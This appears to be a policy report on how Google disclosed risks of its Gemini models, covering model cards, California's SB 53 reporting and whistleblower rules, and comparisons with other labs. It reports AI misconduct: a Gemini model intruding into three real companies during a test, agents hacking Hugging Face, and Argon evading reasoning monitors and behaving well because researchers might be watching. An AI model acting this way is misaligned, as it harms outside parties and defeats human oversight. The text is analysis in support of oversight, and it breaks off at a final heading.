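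Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document summarising a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Google published the report that month, weeks after the model's release. An AI governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

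In August, a group of British lawmakers told Google in a letter that the delay was "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that the model card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" and that Google had refused to confirm whether bodies such as UK AISI had taken part in testing. Google DeepMind then told Fortune (2025) that UK AISI and other outside testers check its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It also said it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

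Google didn't mention government testing in April, so the public learned only about five months after release that a government body had tested the model. Google described the checks as part of its development process but gave no date for UK AISI's tests, so the statement doesn't establish how early British officials had access.

### Alert thresholds from Deep Think to Gemini 3.1 Pro

On 1 August 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which takes longer to answer than the ordinary model and explores several approaches in parallel. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google reviewed the model under the framework because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models. It had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but still struggled with the hardest realistic tasks. It might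 also have reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google was still evaluating that risk when it gave subscribers access, but had added precautionary safeguards.

According to The Decoder, the CBRN finding meant that the model could significantly help people with few resources develop weapons of mass destruction. That is close to the definition of the CCL itself, which is higher than the alert threshold, so readers could easily have thought that Google had found something worse than it had.

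A slower version of the same model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the version for subscribers reached bronze. Google gave the slower version only to selected mathematicians and researchers. More thinking time could help with dangerous tasks as well as with mathematics, but the findings The Decoder reports are for the subscriber version.

Google was much more punctual with Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, dates its card 18 November 2025, the day the model was released, and Google published a separate report on its framework assessment that month. For cyber risk, Google studied how far the model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks if someone built it into a larger AI system. Readers could see what kind of harm Google was estimating, but since version 3.0 the framework had given them no number to compare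 the estimate with.

Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. By that month, the public had known for at least six months that Gemini models were past this threshold. ConductAtlas quotes the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, in which Google acknowledged that the model's cyber capabilities had increased since Gemini 3 Pro. Both models received the same label although the newer one was more capable, so nobody could tell from the label alone how close a model was to the critical capability level (CCL).

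### Gemini 4 Argon before its safety report

On 21 July 2026, Google released three smaller models and also mentioned Gemini 4, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026). 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google called the work its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". The public now knew that a large model was coming but knew nothing about its capabilities.

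Google announced Argon on 30 September and gave it first to cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. The Indian Express reported that Google had limited access because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Google also disclosed that Argon had found a flaw that other leading models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide, and that the flaw exposed sensitive personal information. The public therefore had good evidence on 30 September that Argon was strong in cyber security, but no comparable evidence about biology. The Indian Express didn't mention biology as a reason for the restrictions in its report on the announcement.

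Google wrote that it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process for pre-release model access". The process was therefore under way by 30 September, but the statement does not show when officials first received the model or whether they had finished testing it. If Google used the 30 days of access in President Trump's June order, officials could have had Argon from 31 August.

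The defenders could test Argon on real software with its cyber guardrails removed. Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon*, published a month later, describes the programme's terms. Fairwind had more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments and national cyber security authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Partners must log each employee's use and run background checks, and they may not pass on their access or create malware. Testing Argon could teach them a great deal about its ability to find flaws but very little about how Google's own researchers were using it.

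On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers and published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, described Google's approach to the model's safety. The table shows how much each group could have known by then.

| Date in 2026 | The public | The US government | Trusted testers outside Google |
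|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Google is working on Gemini 4 and describes its pre-training run as its most ambitious | The same, unless Google told it more in private | The same, unless Google told them more in private |
| Just before 30 September | Nothing official about Argon's dangerous capabilities | Possibly its own early test results | Possibly their own early test results |
| 30 September | Argon is strong in cyber security, and Google's engineers use it every day | Whatever its tests have found so far | What Argon can do in cyber security without guardrails |
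| 13 October | Google cannot rule out that Argon is approaching the cyber and biological CCLs | Google's published findings and its own test results | Google's published findings and their own experience |

Because the two releases were 13 days apart, it is also unclear when SB 53 required Google to publish its transparency report. If hospitals or power companies were already using Argon to protect their own systems on 30 September, Google arguably had to publish the report that day. Google could answer that the programme was mainly for evaluation, since it had promised to collect feedback from "early testers" before opening the model to everyone. It may also have published an earlier version of Argon's model card, because the list of model cards gives 13 October only as the date of the latest update.

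### The dates that Google has not given

No one appears to have stated publicly when Argon's training ended, when employees first used it, when Google made its findings about the capability levels, or whether Google notified any government under section 5.2 of the framework. An outsider can narrow down some of these dates, but only roughly.

thezvi, who read both documents, gives Argon's knowledge cutoff as March 2026. The training run therefore included material from as late as March and could not have ended before then. It must have produced a usable model some time before 30 September. If the run was still going when Google mentioned it in July, employees had Argon for at most ten weeks before the announcement, but Google's wording leaves open whether the run had already finished.

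Employees must have started well before the announcement. By 30 September they had already implemented some of the memory savings that Argon agents had found in Google's data centres, and they are unlikely to have done that in a few days.

Under the framework, Google's full assessment was due by 30 September, unless it treated the release to Fairwind partners as low-risk, in which case it could have finished as late as 13 October. Google must have had some view of Argon's cyber capabilities by 30 September, because they were its reason for restricting access. It is unknown whether Google had also reached its conclusion on biology by then.

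The date of any notification is the hardest to establish, because Google might never announce one. Its silence is consistent with three possibilities: it gave notice in confidence, it considered giving notice and decided the conditions were not met, or it never considered it. Google's participation in the voluntary testing process doesn't show which is true, since it could have given officials the model without telling them its own conclusions.

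### Whether the Argon findings call for notice

Google's wording about Argon is weaker than some summaries of it. In the passage thezvi quotes, Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". For biology, it limits the finding to the information the model could give, and for cyber attacks it describes a potential for significant help to attackers. thezvi's summary, that Argon is "potentially crossing key thresholds", goes further. Google was unsure whether the model was even approaching a CCL, and a model that is approaching one has not reached it.

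On a literal reading, these findings do not trigger section 5.2, because Google did not find that Argon "has reached" a CCL. By general release, Google had also added mitigations it considered enough to keep the model safe to use, so Argon would probably not have met the condition about risk either.

The word "unmitigated" has different meanings in the two texts. In the Argon report, it describes the model that Google evaluated, a version without safeguards. In section 5.2, it describes a risk that remains in the real world. A model can show dangerous capabilities in a test without safeguards and still pose little risk to customers who only get the protected version. But Google's employees had the version without cyber guardrails, so for them the two meanings were much closer. Google would probably answer that its baseline controls cover employees.

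One can still reasonably argue that Google should have given notice. It considered the doubt about Argon serious enough to justify new safeguards, which cost money and may block legitimate requests. If the doubt justified those, it could also justify a confidential letter to the government, which would cost much less. This doesn't necessarily mean Google broke its framework, which sets different conditions for safeguards and notices.

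The question also mattered less from 13 October, because publication let every government read that Google had doubts about two CCLs. Section 5.2 would not have required Google to tell any government that much. The clause would have mattered in the weeks before publication. If Google had cancelled the general release on 12 October, the public would have known that Argon was good at finding software flaws but might never have heard about the biological finding.

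Google also could not rule out that the same model, Argon, was approaching the tracked capability level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness. This finding is unusually hard to interpret, because a model can be at that level solely because Google is unsure about control. It is unclear from the summary of the findings whether Google applied the TCL's rules on employee use to Argon.

### What the Argon report covers

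Much of the report's new material concerns risks that could arise inside Google. thezvi lists three assessments that Google had not published for earlier models: how far AI has automated machine learning research within Google DeepMind, what loss-of-control risks its models might pose, and how Argon tends to behave when its instructions and its opportunities conflict. Google spent about five pages on research automation and about ten on the loss-of-control assessment, with a separate part on the assumptions behind it.

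The report also describes Google's controls on AI agents. Google monitors both the reasoning that a model writes out and the actions it takes, and alerts go to a dedicated response team. Google considers monitoring the reasoning one of its most effective techniques. It avoids training the model on the monitors' output, because that might teach the model to hide its reasoning instead of behaving better.

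How much protection this gives depends partly on Argon. thezvi concluded from the report that Argon's reasoning is readable by default and that the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. A model that must hide its reasoning would therefore probably do badly at the most difficult forms of sabotage, but this limit is less reassuring for simple ones, such as leaving a small flaw in a piece of code. thezvi also quotes a test in which Argon decided against hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model behaved well, but its stated reason was that researchers might be watching, and employees who use it for routine work may not look like researchers.

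The most useful numbers for understanding employee use of Argon would be how many people had the model before release, how long they had it, how many alerts their agents set off and how many uses Google classed as high-risk. None of these appears to be public. The most precise figure available comes from newspapers, which have reported that thousands of employees used the model.

The report's sections on outside testing are each about a page long, which is enough space to list the kinds of test and the overall result but leaves little room for the design of the tests or disagreements between the testers and Google. The testers aren't named in the section headings, and the existence of outside testing doesn't show whether a government took part or when the testing began. The testers might have seen Argon months before release or only days before.

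thezvi welcomed the length of the report but found it frustrating to use. He often met scores without any way to tell what they meant, and he noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. In the model card, Google wrote that the results of attempts to break the safeguards "satisfied required launch thresholds", which he found less than comforting. These complaints concern how well an outsider can check the findings. On the decision to release, he was fairly relaxed: he thought Argon was not dangerous enough to cause alarm, and that the practical decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had so far seemed reasonable.

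### Carbon and Neon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, 15 days after it published the Argon report. The release again began with cyber defenders. Diario TI reports that Google had already carried out voluntary tests with the US government, whereas for Argon Google had mentioned only an ongoing process. General release followed on 10 November, according to Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供。複数エージェントによる開発作業にも対応* (2026). The 13-day gap between announcement and general release was the same as for Argon.

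Diario TI reported that on 28 October Google published neither a model card nor a safety report for Carbon, and instead linked to the report on the Gemini 4 family. It also reported that Google's figures on alignment, honesty and patching had no public methodology or independent confirmation. Google DeepMind's list of model cards, which has entries up to 5 November, does not include Carbon. Google may have added a card when it opened the model to the public.

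Google might defend reusing Argon's report for Carbon by saying that Carbon is a later version of the same model. Carbon builds on Argon, and the framework does not require a full assessment of every new version. Google does not appear to have said whether both came from the same foundational run or whether it repeated the full assessment for Carbon.

The question matters because Carbon is better than Argon at the cyber tasks that raised the doubt about Argon. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported that Carbon, tested without guardrails, scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* gives 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already placed at its own critical level for cyber capability. One benchmark can't show that Carbon had reached Google's CCL,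 and the two companies define their levels differently. But readers of the Argon report could reasonably ask whether "cannot rule out approaching" was still the right description, and no new finding was available on 28 October.

Google was very probably already using Carbon internally when the Argon report came out on 13 October. By 28 October, it had watched Carbon work on tasks lasting several days and had gathered enough data from its developers to report a fall in serious alerts. All of this is unlikely to have happened in 15 days. If Carbon was already in use, people who read the report on 13 October took Argon to be Google's strongest model while some employees were already working with a stronger one.

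Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, also said at Carbon's launch that "our researchers and models are working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster," according to Hindustan Times, a claim that bears on the machine learning R&D levels. Two weeks earlier, Google had concluded in the Argon report that AI was not significantly accelerating its research from end to end. Both statements can be true, since a model may help with many tasks while slow experiments or scarce computing power slow the overall research. Still, an outsider would want to know whether Google had repeated the assessment with Carbon.

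Gemini 4 Neon followed roughly seven weeks after Argon's announcement. It was the fourth Gemini 4 model and replaced Argon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google had published the 217-page report on Argon about five weeks before replacing the model. This time Google linked to a model card on the day of release. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* also says that when employees used the model earlier for internal coding, alert rates from the misalignment monitor stayed below Carbon's "already low baselines". Google gave neither the rates nor the length of the comparison. Google described Neon's safeguards against cyber and biological misuse as comparable to Carbon's, which suggests that it took the misuse risk about equally seriously, but the announcement names no capability level.

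Even less is known about the abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has no entry for it, and Google does not appear to have said publicly which capability levels the model had reached.

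## Learning about internal models when the company has not spoken

Some facts about an unreleased model can come out even if Google announces nothing. SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents to the state and protects some employees who raise concerns. Journalists also uncover information, as in September 2026, when a newspaper revealed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' computer systems during a test.

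### Incident reports to the state

The California Legislature defined a *critical safety incident* as any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

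Deception is the only one of these events that counts even if it harms nobody. It could easily happen before release, because a model used by Google's researchers could interfere with the company's monitoring long before any customer had access. But Google would have to notice the deception to report it.

Reaching a critical capability level (CCL) is not an incident, because a CCL concerns what a model could contribute to, while an incident is something that has happened. If Google found that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, it would have no incident to report. Even if thieves then copied the weights, there would be no critical safety incident until someone was hurt.

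A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Cal OES's reporting form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. State officials could therefore learn from a report that a company was using a model internally. But Cal OES may let developers follow a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require any reports to California.

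Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. They use the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Few outsiders would know enough about an event inside Google to explain why it qualifies, although a company attacked by a model might. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. CalMatters (2025) noted that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility", and incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

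Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report annually to the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A reader might learn that developers reported two incidents and that one involved internal use, but not whether either involved Google. A count of zero would also be hard to interpret, because few events meet the definition.

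### Which employees the law protects

California already protected employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 expands the violations they can report, so any employee of a large developer can now tell an agency that the company has broken its own safety framework, failed to send a required summary or misled the public about catastrophic risk.

The law also protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The protection applies if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or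 correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES, even though Google sends its own summaries to Cal OES.

Suppose a biology tester at Google learns that a model in internal use has reached the CBRN CCL and that no government knows. The finding alone breaks no law, and Google only "aims" to notify governments. To be protected when reporting this, the tester would need good reason to believe that Google's handling of the model created a specific danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Protection would be easier to get for a report that Google had started a high-risk internal deployment without the approval its framework requires, if that framework is Google's SB 53 document. An engineer on another team could also report that.

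The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* interprets "covered employee" to include most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but warns that a court may have to settle the question. It criticises the law's high threshold for reporting a danger, which a risk of 49 deaths would not meet. It also notes that the law excludes contractors and outside evaluators, who often do the safety testing, and applies only to employment contracts under California law. DeepMind staff with British contracts would have to rely on British law.

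An employee might also have to prove that the law applies to Google if the company's lawyers dispute it. Google very probably qualifies as a large frontier developer, but in January 2026 the institute counted OpenAI as the only publicly known one, presumably because it looked for public evidence of the computing power used in training.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the law narrowed who was eligible for the protections. According to CalMatters, the experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 recommended extending them to contractors and former employees.

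SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The person who reports gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel and have no claim under SB 53 if a manager found out and retaliated.

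In a lawsuit over retaliation, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation and pay the employee's legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, according to the institute, so the employee's lawsuit is a greater risk to a large company.

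Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that officials who receive a report that a model could help make bioweapons must be able to test whether it is true. The article also reports that the Attorney General's office said it was hiring an AI expert. The public will see only an anonymised annual report from the Attorney General, beginning in 2027.

### Google's own whistleblowing policy

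Google says its internal rules go further than the law. In a company survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google DeepMind said that Google's code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing. It said people can report violations of its public safety framework, misleading statements about AI capabilities, and credible safety concerns even if no specific policy was violated, and that its protection extends to former employees, contractors and research partners. Google said it acknowledges a report within 7 days and reaches an outcome within 90, and that whistleblowers can go to regulators if it misses these deadlines.

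Outsiders can't check most of Google DeepMind's whistleblowing rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the company had no public whistleblowing policy and had not explained why. The code of conduct describes some channels and forbids retaliation, but the deadlines and other details come from Google's survey answers. According to the whistleblower support group AIWI, OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and Anthropic later published its own.

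Two of Google's answers are also hard to reconcile. The survey asked whether the policy protects employees who go to outsiders, such as regulators or accredited journalists, when internal channels fail, and Google answered "broadly protected". But it also said that some of its agreements limit public disclosure, though not reports to regulators. An employee who wanted to tell a newspaper that a model had reached a CCL would be unwise to rely on the first answer without reading the policy and their own contract.

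### The test in May 2026

In May 2026, the Israeli security firm Irregular was testing a Gemini model's cyber skills. The exercise involved an invented company that happened to share a real company's name, and Irregular had mistakenly left internet access open. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model entered the systems of three real companies. According to Google, the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model reportedly retrieved no information.

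Irregular told Google about the incident in late July, at least eight weeks after it happened. Google contacted the affected companies, but the date is not public. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a spokesperson said Google had also notified authorities, but doesn't specify which ones or when. The public learned of the incident only because The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. Google confirmed it on 18 September.

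Google argued that the intrusions did not need public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty" programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find its flaws. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying "the model acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out real attacks. The comparison is weak because companies with bug bounties invite the testing, and these three had not invited Gemini. But Google's point about harm matches the test in California law, as the table shows.

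| Rule | Did it require a report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, access to model weights | No | The model entered other companies' systems, and no account suggests that anyone took its weights |
| SB 53, harm from a catastrophic risk | No | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the harm was nowhere near the required scale |
| SB 53, loss of control | No | Nobody was injured, even if one regards the event as a loss of control |
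| SB 53, deception of the developer | Almost certainly not | No account describes the model deceiving Google, and the internet access was open by mistake |
| Section 5.2 of Google's framework | Not because of the incident | The clause depends on a CCL and an unmitigated risk |
| EU duty to report serious incidents | Probably not | No account mentions serious harm, though the code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
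| Federal incident practices | No | They are voluntary, and the agencies published them only in October |

California had already reached the same decision in a more serious case. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. If the Gemini intrusions had met the threshold, Google's report would have been due by mid-August, about a month before the public learned of them. On the day Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported.

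An event that doesn't meet SB 53's threshold can still end up in court. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A lawsuit like this can make internal documents public, but usually long after the event, and only if the state knows enough to start investigating.

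Sabin describes the model's methods in the Gemini incident as basic, so its success does not show that it had reached the cyber CCL. The accounts also don't identify the model, so outsiders can't tell whether Google's employees were using it at the time or whether it ever reached customers.

### Indirect signs

People outside Google can also look for clues in what the company and its staff publish or let slip. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind of clue could reveal.

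| Sign | That a model exists | What it can do | How Google uses it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' statements | Good, if they name it | Some, usually favourable results | Some | They promote products, and a general remark may fit several models |
| Job notices | Weak | Very weak | Some, for planned work | Google may be hiring for a distant project or replacing people who left |
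| Research papers | Good, if they describe it | Good for the skill tested | Weak | They can appear months later and leave out dangerous results |
| Leaks | Good | Weak, unless the source saw test results | Good for the source's own team | The source may have a grudge or know only part of the story |
| Securities filings | Weak | Almost none | Weak | They describe Alphabet as a whole, and one model may not matter to investors |

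Executives reveal the most about internal models when they talk about the work the models do rather than their scores. When Koray Kavukcuoglu said in October that Google's researchers and models were working "hand in hand", he confirmed that models were taking part in AI research. He did not say which models or how much they sped up the work, and he was speaking at a product launch. SB 53's ban on false statements makes a specific denial of danger somewhat more reliable than a boast about how much models speed up research.

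A job notice is more informative if it describes duties that make sense only for a particular kind of internal model, such as supervising AI agents that run training experiments. A notice for a specialist in biological misuse is harder to interpret. It might mean that Google expects trouble from a coming model, but a burst of hiring after the planned transfer of risk specialists out of DeepMind in September 2026 could also have filled the gaps they left.

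Research papers are better evidence of capability because they usually describe the tests. But it can still be hard to tell how a paper relates to a model in use, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case on scheming found.

Leaks are probably the best source on whether a model exists and what it is for. The report that Google planned coding models only for its staff revealed both but did not mention critical capability levels (CCLs). A leak about a CCL finding is much less likely, because few people would know about it and Google could easily identify them. Employees can also disagree, as they did about Gemini 4's performance before its launch.

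Alphabet's securities filings can show that Google is spending enough to train very large models. They reveal little about any particular model, because the same data centres also serve customers and run older products. A warning in a filing that AI could cause harm may not refer to a specific model.

Several signs are stronger evidence than one if they come from separate sources. Many outlets covered the Gemini intrusions within a few days, but most of what they reported came from The Wall Street Journal's article and Google's confirmation. A reader who treated them as independent reports would have counted the same evidence several times.

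A lack of public signs is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Google and Irregular both knew about the intrusions for weeks before September, and the public heard nothing. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents in tests that Irregular ran, so a journalist who noticed the common contractor could have asked Google whether Irregular had tested Gemini too.

Google is more likely to answer specific questions. When The Wall Street Journal came to Google with details, Google confirmed the incident that week. For a model in internal use, one could ask whether Google has completed a critical capability assessment, whether any high-risk internal deployment has begun, and which agency holds the results. Google can still avoid a direct answer, as it did in April 2025 when asked about government testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

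## How Google compares with other developers and with proposed rules

OpenAI has warned the public about a dangerous capability in a model before releasing it, and Anthropic has given outside evaluators office space, company computers and access to its internal systems. Google does not appear to have done either, although it has let outsiders test internal models. All three companies still decide most of what outsiders learn.

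### Promises to notify governments

In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent a 35-question survey to nine AI companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. In one question, the institute asked whether a company has a written policy to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, "even if the model will not be released".

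The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes the companies' answers. Google chose "Other" and quoted section 5.2 of its framework, rather than choosing the option for a policy that mandates prompt disclosure to a regulator. This suggests that it doesn't regard the clause as a mandate. One other company said it had such a mandate, and another said it had no written requirement to notify anyone. Google's policy falls between the two because it states a conditional aim to disclose.

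Anthropic went further than Google in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which committed it to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the second of its safety levels. Notice depended on what the model could do, so Anthropic could not avoid it by deciding that its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so officials should check the current version before relying on this commitment.

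### OpenAI's early warning about GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. Reuters reported that month, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it began giving selected customers access on 3 September, 27 days after the public announcement.

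Google expressed less doubt about Gemini 4 Argon than OpenAI did about Astra, and published that doubt 13 days after the first outside users got the model. Even if Google had been as unsure about a Gemini model as OpenAI was about Astra, section 5.2 would not have called for a confidential notice.

OpenAI's August statement carried the usual risk of attracting thieves, and the company was still strengthening the controls around the model. But a company can also gain from warning that a model may be dangerously good at hacking, because customers learn from the warning that the model is very capable. OpenAI also had reason to look careful because its agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier. In July, it had also described pausing an internal model. Google has not been under the same pressure, which may partly explain its silence.

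Anthropic's record on early warnings is closer to Google's. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which has advanced cyber capabilities, was available internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

### Reports on risks from internal use

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models and has let outsiders review them. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports several reviews over the past year by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Readers of these reviews can compare the company's argument with an outside reviewer's opinion.

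Google's Argon report covers some of the same topics, but Google published it at general release and does not appear to have promised regular reports on internal use.

OpenAI wrote in its survey answers that internal use worries it because a model with high cyber capability might succeed in copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research, if it also had a tendency to try. OpenAI therefore has a strong reasoning model check its internal coding agents' work, including their written reasoning and every tool they use. The system alerts staff to actions that may go against a user's intentions or company rules. Google described similar monitoring in the Argon report but disclosed less in an earlier survey, the 2025 edition published by the Future of Life Institute. In what appears to be its answer to one question, Google selected none of the listed safeguards for broad internal use, such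 as keeping logs for at least 30 days. It wrote instead that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product, the type of harm and the use.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most direct outside study of Google's internal models. It examines the risk that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR tested internal models and could read the reasoning they wrote out before answering. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they control their agents.

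According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the agents did significant engineering work at the companies. Where progress was easy to verify, such as in finding software flaws or making code faster, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. These weaknesses are reassuring about deliberate sabotage, which requires all three skills, but the tests date from early 2026, before Google announced any Gemini 4 model.

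Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says that METR wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in public. The public version can therefore contain such evidence about a Google model only if Google agreed to release it. Google's participation still showed that the company can let outsiders examine an internal model that has no release date and has not been found to have reached a critical capability level (CCL).

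### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded team can also check whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model, which outsiders cannot learn by questioning the model.

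Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest to the original promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld text. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

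OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, with access to selected unreleased models. They will assess, among other things, OpenAI's claim that its models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, but can't ask them to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

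Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

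According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. Their main worry was that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would be a real drawback in a field with few specialists. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

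These arguments are hard to settle because the same facts can be both commercially valuable and important for judging risk. The best example is probably how fast a model improves its successors, which would interest both a rival and an official trying to decide whether a Gemini model has reached Google's machine learning R&D acceleration level.

A company can also give evaluators extensive access but too little time to use it properly. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

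Business ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will be paid directly by Anthropic for its evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator in that position might still be honest, but it could lose a customer if it writes a critical report.

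### How far Google has matched its rivals

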